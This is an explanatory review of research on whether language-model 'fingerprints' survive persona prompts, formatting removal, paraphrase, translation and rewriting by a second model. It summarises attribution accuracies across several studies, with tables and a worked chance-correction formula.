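# Do Language Models Stay Identifiable Under Persona Prompts, Paraphrase and Style Instructions?

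## What a model fingerprint is and how its persistence is tested

A model fingerprint is a set of unintended regularities in a language model's ordinary output that lets an observer tell which model wrote a text. These include how often the model uses the word "the", how it opens an answer, and how readily it produces a bulleted list. A trained program can use them to identify which of five models wrote an ordinary text more than 95% of the time. It is less clear how well they persist when someone tells the model to play a character, a second model rewrites the text, or an editor strips out the formatting.

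A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of text, which adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The text a user gives the model is called a prompt. Many applications put a system prompt before it, a standing instruction that sets the model's task or manner for the whole conversation. A system prompt might tell the model that it is a patent specialist writing a patent abstract. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of texts. Unlike a prompt, it changes the weights, and the change persists regardless of later prompts.

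A model's fingerprint consists mostly of slight differences in how often it uses certain words, character sequences and grammatical patterns (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024, *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*). A classifier can combine many of these weak clues, so a text need not contain any telltale phrase. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) caution that when researchers reach a model through a company's online interface, the fingerprint may come partly from the software that serves the model.

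*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes watermarks from fingerprints by whether the method is intrusive. Someone deliberately embeds a watermark in a model, a dataset or a text, and a verifier later checks for it with a key. A fingerprint needs no preparation. The verifier compares the text with known samples and judges the resemblance, so the conclusion is probabilistic. Researchers use the two terms inconsistently. The survey gives the example of training a model to give a secret response to a secret trigger, which some researchers call "instructional fingerprinting" and others call "backdoor watermarking", though it is a watermark by the survey's definition.

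Attribution, which means naming the model that wrote a text, also differs from deciding whether a human or a machine wrote it, and a system can be good at one but poor at the other. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave current language models a single text and asked both questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched purpose-built detectors at telling human prose from AI prose, yet it named the right company for only 22.6% of AI-written texts. Robustness results for one task do not carry over to the other either. When McGovern and colleagues ran texts through a paraphrasing program, their human-or-machine classifier dropped from 0.992 to 0.761 on F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. That drop does not show whether one model's paraphrased text could still be told from another's.

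### The standard experiment

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues ran the attribution experiment that later studies build on. They had some reason to expect it to fail, because the models they compared share a basic architecture, a training objective and much of their training data.

The team chose five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. All five received the same prompts from UltraChat, a large collection of dialogues and instructions. Otherwise, a classifier could separate the models by topic. The team collected 11,000 answers from each model, labelled them by source, and used 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.

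They built the attribution classifier by adding a final layer, with one output per candidate model, to LLM2vec, an existing program that converts a text into a long list of numbers (an embedding). They trained the two together on the labelled answers, using at most the first 512 tokens of each. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of the held-out answers. The chance level, from random guessing among five equally common candidates, is 20%.

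If all five models drew their answers from the same distribution, no classifier could beat chance, so the accuracy measures how distinguishable the models are. It is better treated as a lower bound, because a weaker classifier misses some of the differences between their answers. When Sun and colleagues replaced LLM2vec with older embedding models, accuracy on the same answers fell to between 90.5% and 92.1%.

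Related models are harder to separate. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, the classifier's accuracy was 59.8%, against a chance level of 25%. In pairwise comparisons, accuracy ranged from 63.1% (for the two middle sizes) to 85.5%. As a control, the team also had the classifier tell apart answers that one model had produced at five settings of temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Accuracy was 37.9%, against a chance level of 20%, so temperature has a detectable effect on the answers, but a much weaker one than the model's identity.

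Sun and colleagues collected the chat answers between November 2024 and February 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since. The basic result has held up on newer ones. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) retrained the same kind of classifier on five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with nearly 30,000 texts from each. It scored 99.56%, even though the prompts confined every model to short, continuous prose with no headings or lists. Modarres and colleagues reached 81.4% with eight models from eight families, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. That lower figure is weak evidence that newer models write more alike, because the study used a much simpler classifier, only 799 prompts, and more candidate models.

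### Correcting for chance

The number of candidates makes raw accuracies awkward to compare. Suppose a classifier truly recognises a share *k* of the texts and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy will be *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance, and solving for *k* gives

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

The result is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect score. With five candidates, an accuracy of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 50%. With eight candidates, it becomes (0.60 − 0.125) / 0.875, or about 54%. The last column of the table below shows the published accuracies after applying this formula.

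| Candidates | Study | Chance | Accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat models from 2024 | Sun and colleagues | 20% | 97.1% | 96% |
| Five newer and older model families | Ko and colleagues | 20% | 99.6% | 99% |
| Eight model families | Modarres and colleagues | 12.5% | 81.4% | 79% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | Sun and colleagues | 25% | 59.8% | 46% |
| Two sizes of Llama 3.1 | Modarres and colleagues | 50% | 61.4% | 23% |
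| One model at five temperatures | Sun and colleagues | 20% | 37.9% | 22% |

The Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 rows show why correcting for guessing is useful. Their raw accuracies are almost the same, but the corrected Qwen2.5 figure is about twice the Llama 3.1 figure. The correction accounts only for the number of candidates, not for how similar they are, how long the texts are, or how much training data the classifier had, so corrected figures from different studies are still only roughly comparable.

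### Held-out prompts and closed lists

An attribution score can be misleadingly high when the same prompts appear in both the training and the test set. A model that answers "write a poem about time" twice will tend to produce two similar poems, and a classifier can match the second to the first without having learned anything general about how that model writes. Sun and colleagues measured this resemblance with a standard word-overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. Answers to the same prompt averaged 0.660 when they came from the same model and 0.499 when they came from different models.

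The remedy is to split the data by prompt. Modarres and colleagues divided their prompts into five groups, trained a classifier on four and tested it on the fifth. They kept all answers to a prompt, and all edited versions of those answers, in the same group. If an answer is in the training set and its paraphrase is in the test set, the classifier may be recognising the content of that answer rather than the model's fingerprint.

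A harder test is to hold out a whole source of prompts. Sun and colleagues did this with four smaller open models (chance 25%), training on answers to one prompt collection and testing on answers to another. Accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 99.1% for every pairing. Modarres and colleagues saw a larger effect, with average accuracy falling from 81.4% to 75.5%, and to about 68% on the least familiar prompt sources. The fingerprint generalises beyond the training prompts, though how well depends on the new prompts.

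Nearly all of these experiments also use a closed list, so the classifier must name one of the models it was trained on, even when the true source is not among them. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this by leaving models out one at a time. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. This is useful for seeing which models resemble each other, but someone relying on the classifier to trace a real text of unknown origin would confidently name the wrong model.

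Ko and colleagues tested a method that can reject every candidate model when none explains a text well. It did so for 68.2% and 74.6% of the texts from two models unrelated to the candidates. But for seven recent models from Chinese developers, also not candidates, it did so for at most 0.4% of the texts and attributed nearly all of them to GPT, Claude or Gemini. The option to reject every candidate apparently gives little protection when an unlisted model writes like a listed one.

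Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, then asked five current models to name the author of each text without a list of candidates or any samples. The best of the five, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35.1% of those from the other eight companies. It almost never named the exact model. Among 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, it was right once, and it usually named an older model from the same company instead.

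That failure is partly due to the observer, since a model can hardly name a release that its training data does not cover. Observers' limited knowledge also explains some of the confusions between companies. The three strongest observers in the study attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. The texts may share Claude's habits, or the observers may not have recognised the source and guessed a familiar name. From the reasons the observers gave, Desai and colleagues concluded that such guessing explains most of the cases in which open models were mistaken for Claude. Kimi K3 was one of two exceptions, because its texts did show traits that the observers associate with Claude, such as dry wit.

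### Altering the prompt or the finished text

Researchers test whether a fingerprint persists by trying to disturb it, which they can do in two places. The first is the prompt. A persona prompt tells the model to speak or act as a character or in a role. A style instruction sets the tone, format, length or manner without assigning a character. In both cases the model writes a new text, so anything about the text may change, including its topics.

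Researchers can also alter the finished text, by stripping its formatting or having a second model paraphrase it. These edits can only remove or overwrite features the source model produced, though a second model may also add patterns of its own. Sun and colleagues tested both approaches. They put instructions about length and format in the prompt, and they shuffled and rewrote the text afterwards.

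Even an ordinary prompt can make a model's fingerprint much harder to detect. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on general prompts and tested it on several types of task. It correctly identified which of eight models had written 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 35.9% of rewrites of a supplied passage. A task that dictates most of the content leaves less room for a model's own habits. A low score under a persona prompt could therefore come from the task as much as from the persona, so a careful study holds the task constant.

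Researchers can test whether a fingerprint persists in altered texts by using a classifier retrained on texts altered in the same way, or one trained only on ordinary texts. Retraining shows whether the models can still be told apart after the change, while keeping the original classifier shows whether the patterns it learned from ordinary texts still identify them. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies of fingerprints probably comes from confusing these two tests.

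An attribution classifier might tell two models apart because model A uses bulleted lists in ordinary answers and model B does not. If both are then told to write as a pirate and neither uses lists any more, the original classifier fails. A classifier retrained on the pirate answers could still separate them if model A puts "arr" in every sentence and model B uses sailing metaphors. This would show that the models can still be told apart, but not that the original fingerprint survived, because the retrained classifier relies on a difference in how they play a pirate.

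Testing an unchanged classifier is usually closer to the situation of a real investigator, who does not know what instructions produced a text and has no labelled samples written under them. Ko and colleagues tested Sun and colleagues' method this way. The classifier scored 99.56% on ordinary texts, the kind it was trained on. It scored 95.04% on two new kinds of writing (patent abstracts and forum questions) for which the models had also received a persona system prompt, and 71.98% on the original kinds of writing from later versions of the same model families. The score therefore fell far more with new releases than with the new genres and personas combined. Because genre and persona changed at the same time, the experiment does not show how much of the smaller drop came from each.

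An unchanged classifier may score poorly because it relied on a fragile cue when a more reliable one was available. Ko and colleagues provide good evidence that this happens. Their method, ATLAS, trains a separate lightweight version of a language model to predict each candidate family's texts, then attributes a new text to the family whose version predicts it best. They compared it with Sun and colleagues' method on an existing benchmark, training both on news articles by seven small models and testing them on essays by the same models. Sun and colleagues' method scored 41.1% and ATLAS scored 95.7%, with a chance level of about 14%, so the essays still contained identifying information that the older method didn't use. An unchanged classifier's failure therefore shows that the signal it learned stopped working, but other signals may still be intact.

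### The kinds of feature that carry a fingerprint

A classifier like Sun and colleagues' finds its own cues and does not report them. To learn which parts of a text identify the model, researchers measure chosen features separately. Modarres and colleagues sort them into four groups, and tested each alone on unaltered answers from their eight models (chance 12.5%):

| Kind of feature | Examples | Accuracy alone |
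|---|---|---|
| Layout | length, paragraphs, headings, lists, punctuation counts | 52.4% |
| Grammar and function words | sequences of parts of speech, share of pronouns and connectives | 60.7% |
| Vocabulary | frequencies of words, word pairs and short character strings | 80.1% |
| Meaning | an embedding of the whole answer | 66.0% |

Layout overlaps with surface cues, the term in this literature for visible features of a text such as headings, bold type, punctuation, length and stock openings. These cues are easy to count and remove.

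Function words are common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "and". Researchers have long used them to study human authorship. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) describes how that field identifies writers by function-word frequencies, sentence structure and character sequences. Function words are useful because they carry little topic content, so an author uses them at a fairly steady rate whatever the subject. Something similar seems to be true of language models. In Sun and colleagues' data, Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chat models.

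Vocabulary was the strongest single group, and adding the other three raised accuracy only to 81.4%. Overlap between the groups explains some of this. A count of all words includes the function words, and the character strings include fragments of grammar such as word endings. The embedding mixes content and form more than the other three groups do. It is meant to represent what a text is about, but Modarres and colleagues found that its accuracy fell when they removed only formatting and punctuation, so it must also encode some of the form. Showing that a model can be identified by its ideas therefore requires more than a good score from an embedding; it requires a test that changes the wording while keeping the ideas the same.

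## Removing formatting, punctuation and word order

The mildest way to remove visible cues is to ask the model to leave them out. Sun and colleagues tested this on four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Their classifier identified the right model from ordinary answers 96.3% of the time (chance 25%). They then added a request to every prompt for plain text only, with no bold or italic type, lists, HTML or markdown (the typed symbols that chat applications display as headings, bullets and bold type). Accuracy fell to 91.4%. When they instead requested a single paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy was 93.0%.

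These scores come from retrained classifiers, so a classifier trained only on ordinary answers might have done worse. The plain-text instruction lowered accuracy by about five points, which more than doubled the classifier's error rate, from 3.7% to 8.6%.

Neither instruction isolates formatting, because the model writes a different answer in response. In one of the paper's examples, the plain-text instruction removed one difference between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 but created another. The user wanted cheeses that could replace Brie in a recipe. GPT-4o, which was not part of this accuracy test, ordinarily gave a numbered list of five, with the names in bold. Under the instruction, it wrote two sentences recommending two cheeses. Llama 3.1 dropped the symbols but kept the list, giving six cheeses, each with its name, a colon and a description.

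Some punctuation, such as the em dash, also survives a request for plain text. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models from five companies write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to use flowing prose and no markdown. With the instruction, eleven models produced no headings, bullets, bold type or numbered lists, and the twelfth produced very few. In a second experiment, Freeburg also told four of the models not to use em dashes. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

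| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.51 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 0.15 |
| No markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 0.00 |

Freeburg argues that em dashes persist because they are ordinary prose punctuation, so an instruction against markdown does not cover them. That fits GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, but not Claude Opus 4.6, which nearly stopped using them without being told to. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 use em dashes at fairly similar rates in ordinary essays but at very different rates in plain-text ones. A retrained classifier could use that difference to tell them apart, while an unchanged classifier that had learned to associate em dashes with Claude would make mistakes. This is a guess, because Freeburg measured punctuation rather than attribution, and on only about ten essays per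 model and condition. The low rate for GPT-5.4 suggests that a company can remove such a habit between releases.

Current models also cite punctuation as a reason when they name the company behind a text. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the three strongest observers associated GPT with curly quotation marks and no comma before the "and" in a list, Gemini with a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, and Claude with spaces around its dashes. Claude Opus 5.5 cited these habits less than half as often as Gemini 4 Argon did. Yet on texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company 97.8% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. This is only weak evidence that a capable observer can do without punctuation, because a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer.

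### Editing the finished text

Sun and colleagues edited answers after the models had written them, which kept the content fixed. They made four kinds of edits and trained a new classifier on each kind of edited text. They tested the five chat models from their main experiment, the four small open models, and the base versions of those four. A base model has been trained on a large body of text but not yet trained to follow instructions.

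| Text given to the classifier | What remains | Chat models (chance 20%) | Small open models (chance 25%) | Base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Special characters removed | Words in order | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words shuffled | Word frequencies | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Markdown only | Arrangement of headings, lists, bold type and so on | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
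| Letters shuffled | Letter frequencies | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |

Removing special characters deletes all punctuation, markdown symbols and extra white space. Accuracy falls by only two points for the chat models but by twelve for the base models, probably because the base models' wording is less distinctive. When Sun and colleagues looked for each base model's characteristic phrases, they found mostly common words such as "the", "to" and "you".

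Shuffling the remaining words removes grammar, phrases and stock openings but keeps the number of times each word occurs. The 88.9% accuracy on shuffled text therefore means that word frequencies alone are enough to identify which model wrote most answers. A much simpler classifier using only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5% on the chat models. Its most useful phrases were used for linking or emphasis and said little about the topic. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "according to" and "based on".

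Shuffling the letters removes the words. The five chat models use letters at almost identical rates, and accuracy drops to 39.1%. That is still nearly double chance, and some of the excess may come from answer length, which shuffling does not change.

The markdown-only test does the reverse, keeping headings, bold and italic type, numbered lists, bullets and code blocks, and replacing all other text with "xxx". With the content hidden, the classifier still identified the right chat model 73.1% of the time. For example, GPT-4o tends to put the key point of each numbered item in bold, while many of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers have no bold type or headings at all. The test works poorly on base models because they mostly write plain text.

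A classifier that sees only formatting identifies 73.1% of the chat models' answers, but formatting isn't necessary, since a classifier that sees none of it scores 95.1%. The cues are redundant. If the two classifiers were tested on the same answers, both were right on at least 73.1 + 95.1 − 100 = 68.2% of them. The two-point drop after removing special characters measures what those characters add to the words, and is a poor measure of how much they reveal alone. Openings are also redundant, since the first token of an answer is enough for about 50% accuracy, yet shuffling the words, which hides the opening, lowers accuracy only slightly.

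### Three cumulative edits to answers from eight model families

Modarres and colleagues removed visible cues in three cumulative steps and measured how each step affected each kind of feature. They used one model from each of eight families: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Each model answered the same 799 prompts. About half were open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat, a public collection, a quarter came from a second public collection, and the team designed the rest to cover five types of task. About 95% of the answers were longer than 50 words.

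Their main classifier was logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results for each candidate model, and picks the model with the highest total. The four groups of features contain 25 measures of layout, up to 2,517 of grammar and function words, up to 10,000 of vocabulary, and 1,536 of meaning. The team recomputed all the features after every edit, so the results appear to be for retrained classifiers.

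An invented answer about cut flowers shows what the edits do. The unaltered version, T0, might be:

```
Great question! Cut flowers can last up to two weeks if you
look after them properly. Here are the essentials:

### Daily care

- **Water:** Change it every two days; bacteria build up quickly.
- **Stems:** Trim 1 cm at an angle, so water can get in.
- **Light:** Keep the vase cool — never in direct sun.

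Most bouquets fade because of dirty water, not age. Would you
like some tips for roses or tulips as well?
```

T1 cuts 15 words from each end of any answer longer than 50 words, and fewer from shorter ones. The purpose is to remove stock openings and closings, but the cut is mechanical and can fall in the middle of a sentence:

```
properly. Here are the essentials:

### Daily care

- **Water:** Change it every two days; bacteria build up quickly.
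- **Stems:** Trim 1 cm at an angle, so water can get in.
- **Light:** Keep the vase cool — never in direct sun.

Most bouquets fade because of
```

T2 also strips the markdown symbols, indentation and extra white space. It keeps ordinary punctuation and capitals:

```
properly. Here are the essentials:
Daily care
Water: Change it every two days; bacteria build up quickly.
Stems: Trim 1 cm at an angle, so water can get in.
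Light: Keep the vase cool — never in direct sun.
Most bouquets fade because of
```

T3 also puts everything in lower case, deletes punctuation, symbols and emojis, and runs the text together:

```
properly here are the essentials daily care water change it every
two days bacteria build up quickly stems trim 1 cm at an angle so
water can get in light keep the vase cool never in direct sun most
bouquets fade because of
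```

The greeting, the closing offer and the list formatting are gone, but all the other words remain in their original order. The short commands (change, trim, keep) still suggest a list, and a program can still count function words such as "the" and "at".

The next table gives the accuracy for each kind of feature (chance is 12.5%). The last column shows how much of each kind's original lead over chance remains at T3.

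| Kind of feature | T0 | T1 | T2 | T3 | Lead over chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 52.4% | 48.8% | 41.9% | 25.6% | 33% |
| Grammar and function words | 60.7% | 58.9% | 56.3% | 49.6% | 77% |
| Vocabulary | 80.1% | 76.3% | 72.5% | 67.8% | 82% |
| Meaning | 66.0% | 60.8% | 56.2% | 50.9% | 72% |
| All four | 81.4% | 76.1% | 71.9% | 67.0% | 79% |

Layout features lose two thirds of their lead, while vocabulary features lose less than a fifth. The largest drop for layout comes at T3, when punctuation is removed, rather than at T2, when headings and bullets are removed. Layout features evidently depended heavily on commas, colons and full stops, partly because the program needs full stops to count sentences. By T3, almost the only layout features that can still vary are the length of the answer and how often it repeats the same word pairs and triples, but these are enough to identify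 models at twice the chance level.

The vocabulary features ignore capitalization, so their loss at T3 must come from punctuation, which the short character strings capture. The loss at T1 may show that openings and closings are distinctive, but it may also occur because the edit leaves the classifier with 30 fewer words. From T1 onwards, vocabulary alone does slightly better than all four feature groups together, probably because features that are no longer informative add noise when there are few training texts.

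The same pattern appeared with another classifier and in two other languages. With a small neural network instead of logistic regression, the layout score fell from 59.9% to 29.4% between T0 and T3, and the vocabulary score fell from 79.7% to 68.0%. When models answered translated prompts, the vocabulary score fell from 87.0% to 78.9% in Persian and from 83.8% to 74.0% in Chinese, while the layout score ended at about 30% in both.

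A cue that survives editing can still weaken when the topic changes. When Modarres and colleagues tested unaltered answers to prompts from a source the classifier had not trained on, vocabulary lost 4.6 points and layout only 1.7. Layout is the easiest cue to erase, but it depends least on what the prompt asks for.

Results vary more between closely related models. Across six pairs of Llama models, the combined features kept between 52% and 86% of their lead over chance at T3. Layout features are usually weak, but one pair from another family is an exception. Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B is distilled from Mistral NeMo 12B, meaning it is a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one. Layout features alone told the two apart 98.4% of the time even at T3, when little but length and repetition remained.

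### Why the two studies' figures differ

After removing punctuation and markdown, Sun and colleagues still identified the model behind 95.1% of the chat models' answers, while Modarres and colleagues did so for 67.0%. Most of this gap comes from how the two teams measured. Modarres and colleagues had eight candidate models instead of five, and they also cut the ends off the answers. They trained on roughly 640 answers per model, while Sun and colleagues used 10,000. Sun and colleagues' classifier kept improving as they gave it more text, and with only ten training samples its accuracy on the four small open models was 40.3%.

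The type of classifier matters too. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a large embedding model on the task, whereas Modarres and colleagues fitted weights to fixed features. The fairest comparison is between the two logistic regressions that used word frequencies, and there the studies nearly agree. After correction for chance, Sun and colleagues' figure falls from 85.5% to 82%, and Modarres and colleagues' figure for vocabulary at T0 falls from 80.1% to 77%.

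Words were also a stronger cue than formatting in both studies. Formatting scored higher in Sun and colleagues' test, at 66% after correction for chance, compared with 46% for Modarres and colleagues' layout features. One likely reason is that the markdown-only text keeps the order of headings, bold phrases and list items, while the layout features record only totals for the whole answer.

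## Rewriting, translation and summary by a second model

A second model can replace the words of an answer, whereas stripping punctuation and formatting leaves most of them in place. Sun and colleagues gave every answer to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with one of three instructions: paraphrase it while keeping its meaning, translate it into Chinese, or summarise it in one paragraph. They then trained a new classifier on each set of rewritten texts.

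| Text given to the classifier | Chat models (chance 20%) | Small open models (chance 25%) | Base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

The paper's table for this experiment gives 97.8% for the chat models' original answers, but the rest of the paper gives 97.1%. The 97.8% is probably a misprint, and the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

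Sun and colleagues conclude that an answer's meaning does more to identify its source than its exact wording. The paraphrases and translations support this only in part, because GPT-4o mini was not told to change the layout. A Chinese translation contains hardly any English words, but it can keep the headings, the bold type and the order of the points. Formatting alone had been enough to identify 73.1% of the chat models' answers, so it could account for much of the 91.8%. The base models are a better test because they write mostly plain text. Translation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 13 points on their texts, compared with five on the chat models' answers. The classifier still identified 74.0% of the base models' translated texts, and Markdown and English vocabulary can explain little of that result.

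Summarizing removes more of the original answer than rewriting or translating does, because a single paragraph has no lists or headings and omits most of the detail. The 58.1% accuracy for the chat models is about 48% after correction for chance. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from differences in the content each model includes. Sun and colleagues also had a language model describe the differences between pairs of answers to the same prompt. It described GPT-4o's answers as detailed, with background and broader context, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's as direct and limited to the essentials. A summary of a detailed answer probably covers more points than a summary of a terse one.

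### Paraphrasing with and without surface cues

Modarres and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini, but gave it stricter instructions. For a partial paraphrase, it reworded about a third of the ordinary sentences in an answer. For a full paraphrase, it had to change the wording and sentence structure throughout while keeping every fact, the tone, the broad organisation into paragraphs and lists, and the length to within about 15%. The team then applied T3, their strongest cleaning step, to some of the paraphrases. The table gives accuracy in telling the eight model families apart (chance 12.5%).

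| Kind of feature | Original | Partial paraphrase | Full paraphrase | T3 only | Full paraphrase and T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 52.4% | 50.9% | 48.1% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Grammar and function words | 60.7% | 58.2% | 53.3% | 49.6% | 41.8% |
| Vocabulary | 80.1% | 74.4% | 68.2% | 67.8% | 53.9% |
| Meaning | 66.0% | 63.7% | 57.8% | 50.9% | 41.9% |
| All four | 81.4% | 77.9% | 71.9% | 67.0% | 55.9% |

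As with T3 alone, these scores appear to come from retrained classifiers. With all the features combined, paraphrasing lowers the score by 9.6 points, T3 by 14.4, and both together by 25.5, slightly more than the sum of the separate drops. Paraphrasing and stripping evidently remove largely different cues, and a classifier that loses one set can partly rely on the other. If they removed the same cues, the combined drop would be smaller than the sum.

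A classifier that uses vocabulary keeps 82% of its lead over chance after a full paraphrase. Either GPT-4o mini reused many of the source model's words despite its instructions, or it replaced them so consistently that a retrained classifier could learn the replacements. A classifier that uses the embedding, which is meant to capture meaning, keeps only slightly more, 85%. The paraphraser was told to preserve the meaning exactly, so a measure of meaning alone should have kept more. This is further evidence that the embedding also encodes wording.

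Closely related models come closer to being indistinguishable. For the six pairs of Llama models, accuracy with all features fell from 62.1–70.7% on the original answers to 54.7–59.9% after full paraphrase and T3, where chance is 50%. Paraphrasing also removed most of the unusual layout signal that separated Mistral NeMo from the smaller model distilled from it. Accuracy with layout features for that pair was 98.4% after T3 alone, but 63.8% when a full paraphrase came first. After T3, those features reflect little except length and repetition, and GPT-4o mini had instructions to preserve length, so the signal probably came from the distilled model's tendency to repeat itself.

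Classification is also more accurate with more text. Modarres and colleagues paraphrased and stripped answers of at least 400 words, then gave the classifier part or all of each. Accuracy was about 22% with fifty words from the beginning or middle, about 27% with fifty from the end, and about 50% with the whole answer. The end was the most informative part at every length they tried, even though T3 had already cut the last 15 words. This may be because models differ in whether they close with a summary, a warning or a recommendation, and a paraphrase preserves that choice.

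### Recognising a model in another language

Sun and colleagues' Chinese texts were all translated from English answers. A model that writes directly in Chinese might leave a different fingerprint. Modarres and colleagues tested this by translating their prompts into Persian and Chinese and having the eight models answer in those languages. When training and testing used the same language, the fingerprint survived rewriting better than in English. After full paraphrase and T3, accuracy with all features was 66.5% in Persian and 67.3% in Chinese.

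The classifier scored much lower when it was trained in one language and tested, without changes, in another. The team left out the vocabulary features for this test because words and character strings depend on the language and script. With the remaining features, accuracy averaged 33.4% over the six directions. It was lowest from Persian to English (19.7%) and highest from English to Chinese (39.0%). Full paraphrasing did not lower the average (33.9%), but T3 cut it to 24.1%, so roughly half of what carries over between languages seems to lie in layout, punctuation and the ends of answers. Layout features alone averaged 29.7%, almost as high as the embedding's 30.6%.

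The language a classifier is trained on also makes a large difference. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on news articles in 18 languages, written by human journalists and seven older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. The best classifiers had an F1 score of 0.93 when trained on all 18 languages. When classifiers were trained on one language and tested on all 18, the best scores were 0.43 for training on English, 0.56 for Spanish and 0.68 for Russian.

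La Cava and colleagues suggest that Russian's rich system of word endings makes a classifier learn deeper patterns. Kinship between languages explains part of the gap, since eight of the 18 test languages are Slavic, but not all of it, since Russian also transferred better than Spanish to Hungarian, Greek, Arabic and Chinese. English may be a poor training language because models write it most fluently and most similarly to one another. English texts were relatively hard to attribute even for classifiers trained on all 18 languages.

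Some classifiers trained in one language work almost perfectly in another when the texts are long. In *MultiGhostBench*, Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had five recent models, including versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, write 928 books in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, to identify which model wrote each book. Trained on Italian books, it scored 0.981 on Spanish ones. Chinese was the hardest language to transfer to, with an average score of 0.582 from the other five. Methods based on word patterns or on how predictable each token is mostly scored near zero. Scores could fall below chance because the classifiers could decline to name a model, which counted as a miss.

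Greco and colleagues removed markup from the books, so headings and bold type cannot explain the classifier's success in Spanish. Subject matter might explain some of it. The classifier, trained on Italian, scored 0.956 on other Italian books in genres from its training data but only 0.676 on Italian books in new genres, a much larger drop than the one from switching to Spanish.

### Whose fingerprint a rewritten text carries

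In the experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Modarres and colleagues, GPT-4o mini rewrote every model's answers. Its own traces therefore appear in all the texts and cannot help a retrained classifier tell the sources apart. The high scores show that traces of the source survive the rewriting, but not that they are stronger than the rewriter's.

Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, tested this by including the rewriter among the candidate authors. The seven candidates were human writers, grouped as one author, and six early language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2. The team trained classifiers on original texts. They then had ChatGPT, PaLM 2 and two specialised paraphrasing programs, Dipper and Pegasus, rewrite other texts by all seven authors, and tested the classifiers on the results without retraining.

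The best classifier scored 0.77 on the unaltered texts. On ChatGPT's rewrites, its score fell by 57.1%, to 0.33, when the original source was counted as the author, but by only 6.9% when ChatGPT was. It mostly attributed texts rewritten by PaLM 2 to PaLM 2 itself. Its errors were spread more evenly across the candidate authors for rewrites by Dipper and Pegasus, which were not candidates themselves.

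This looks like the opposite of Sun and colleagues' result, but the difference between retrained and unchanged classifiers can account for it. Suppose that model A uses "certainly" 10 times in every 10,000 words, model B uses it twice, and model C uses it six times. Suppose also that when C rewrites a text, the rate moves 80% of the way towards C's own:

rate after rewriting = old rate + 0.8 × (C's rate − old rate)

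After C rewrites them, model A's texts use "certainly" at a rate of 6.8 and model B's at a rate of 5.2. A classifier trained only on the models' ordinary texts attributes both to C, whose own rate of 6 is the closest. A classifier retrained on rewritten texts can use the slight difference that remains between A and B. With enough words like this, it can separate the two almost as well as before. A rewritten text can therefore look mostly like the rewriter's work and still be traceable to its source.

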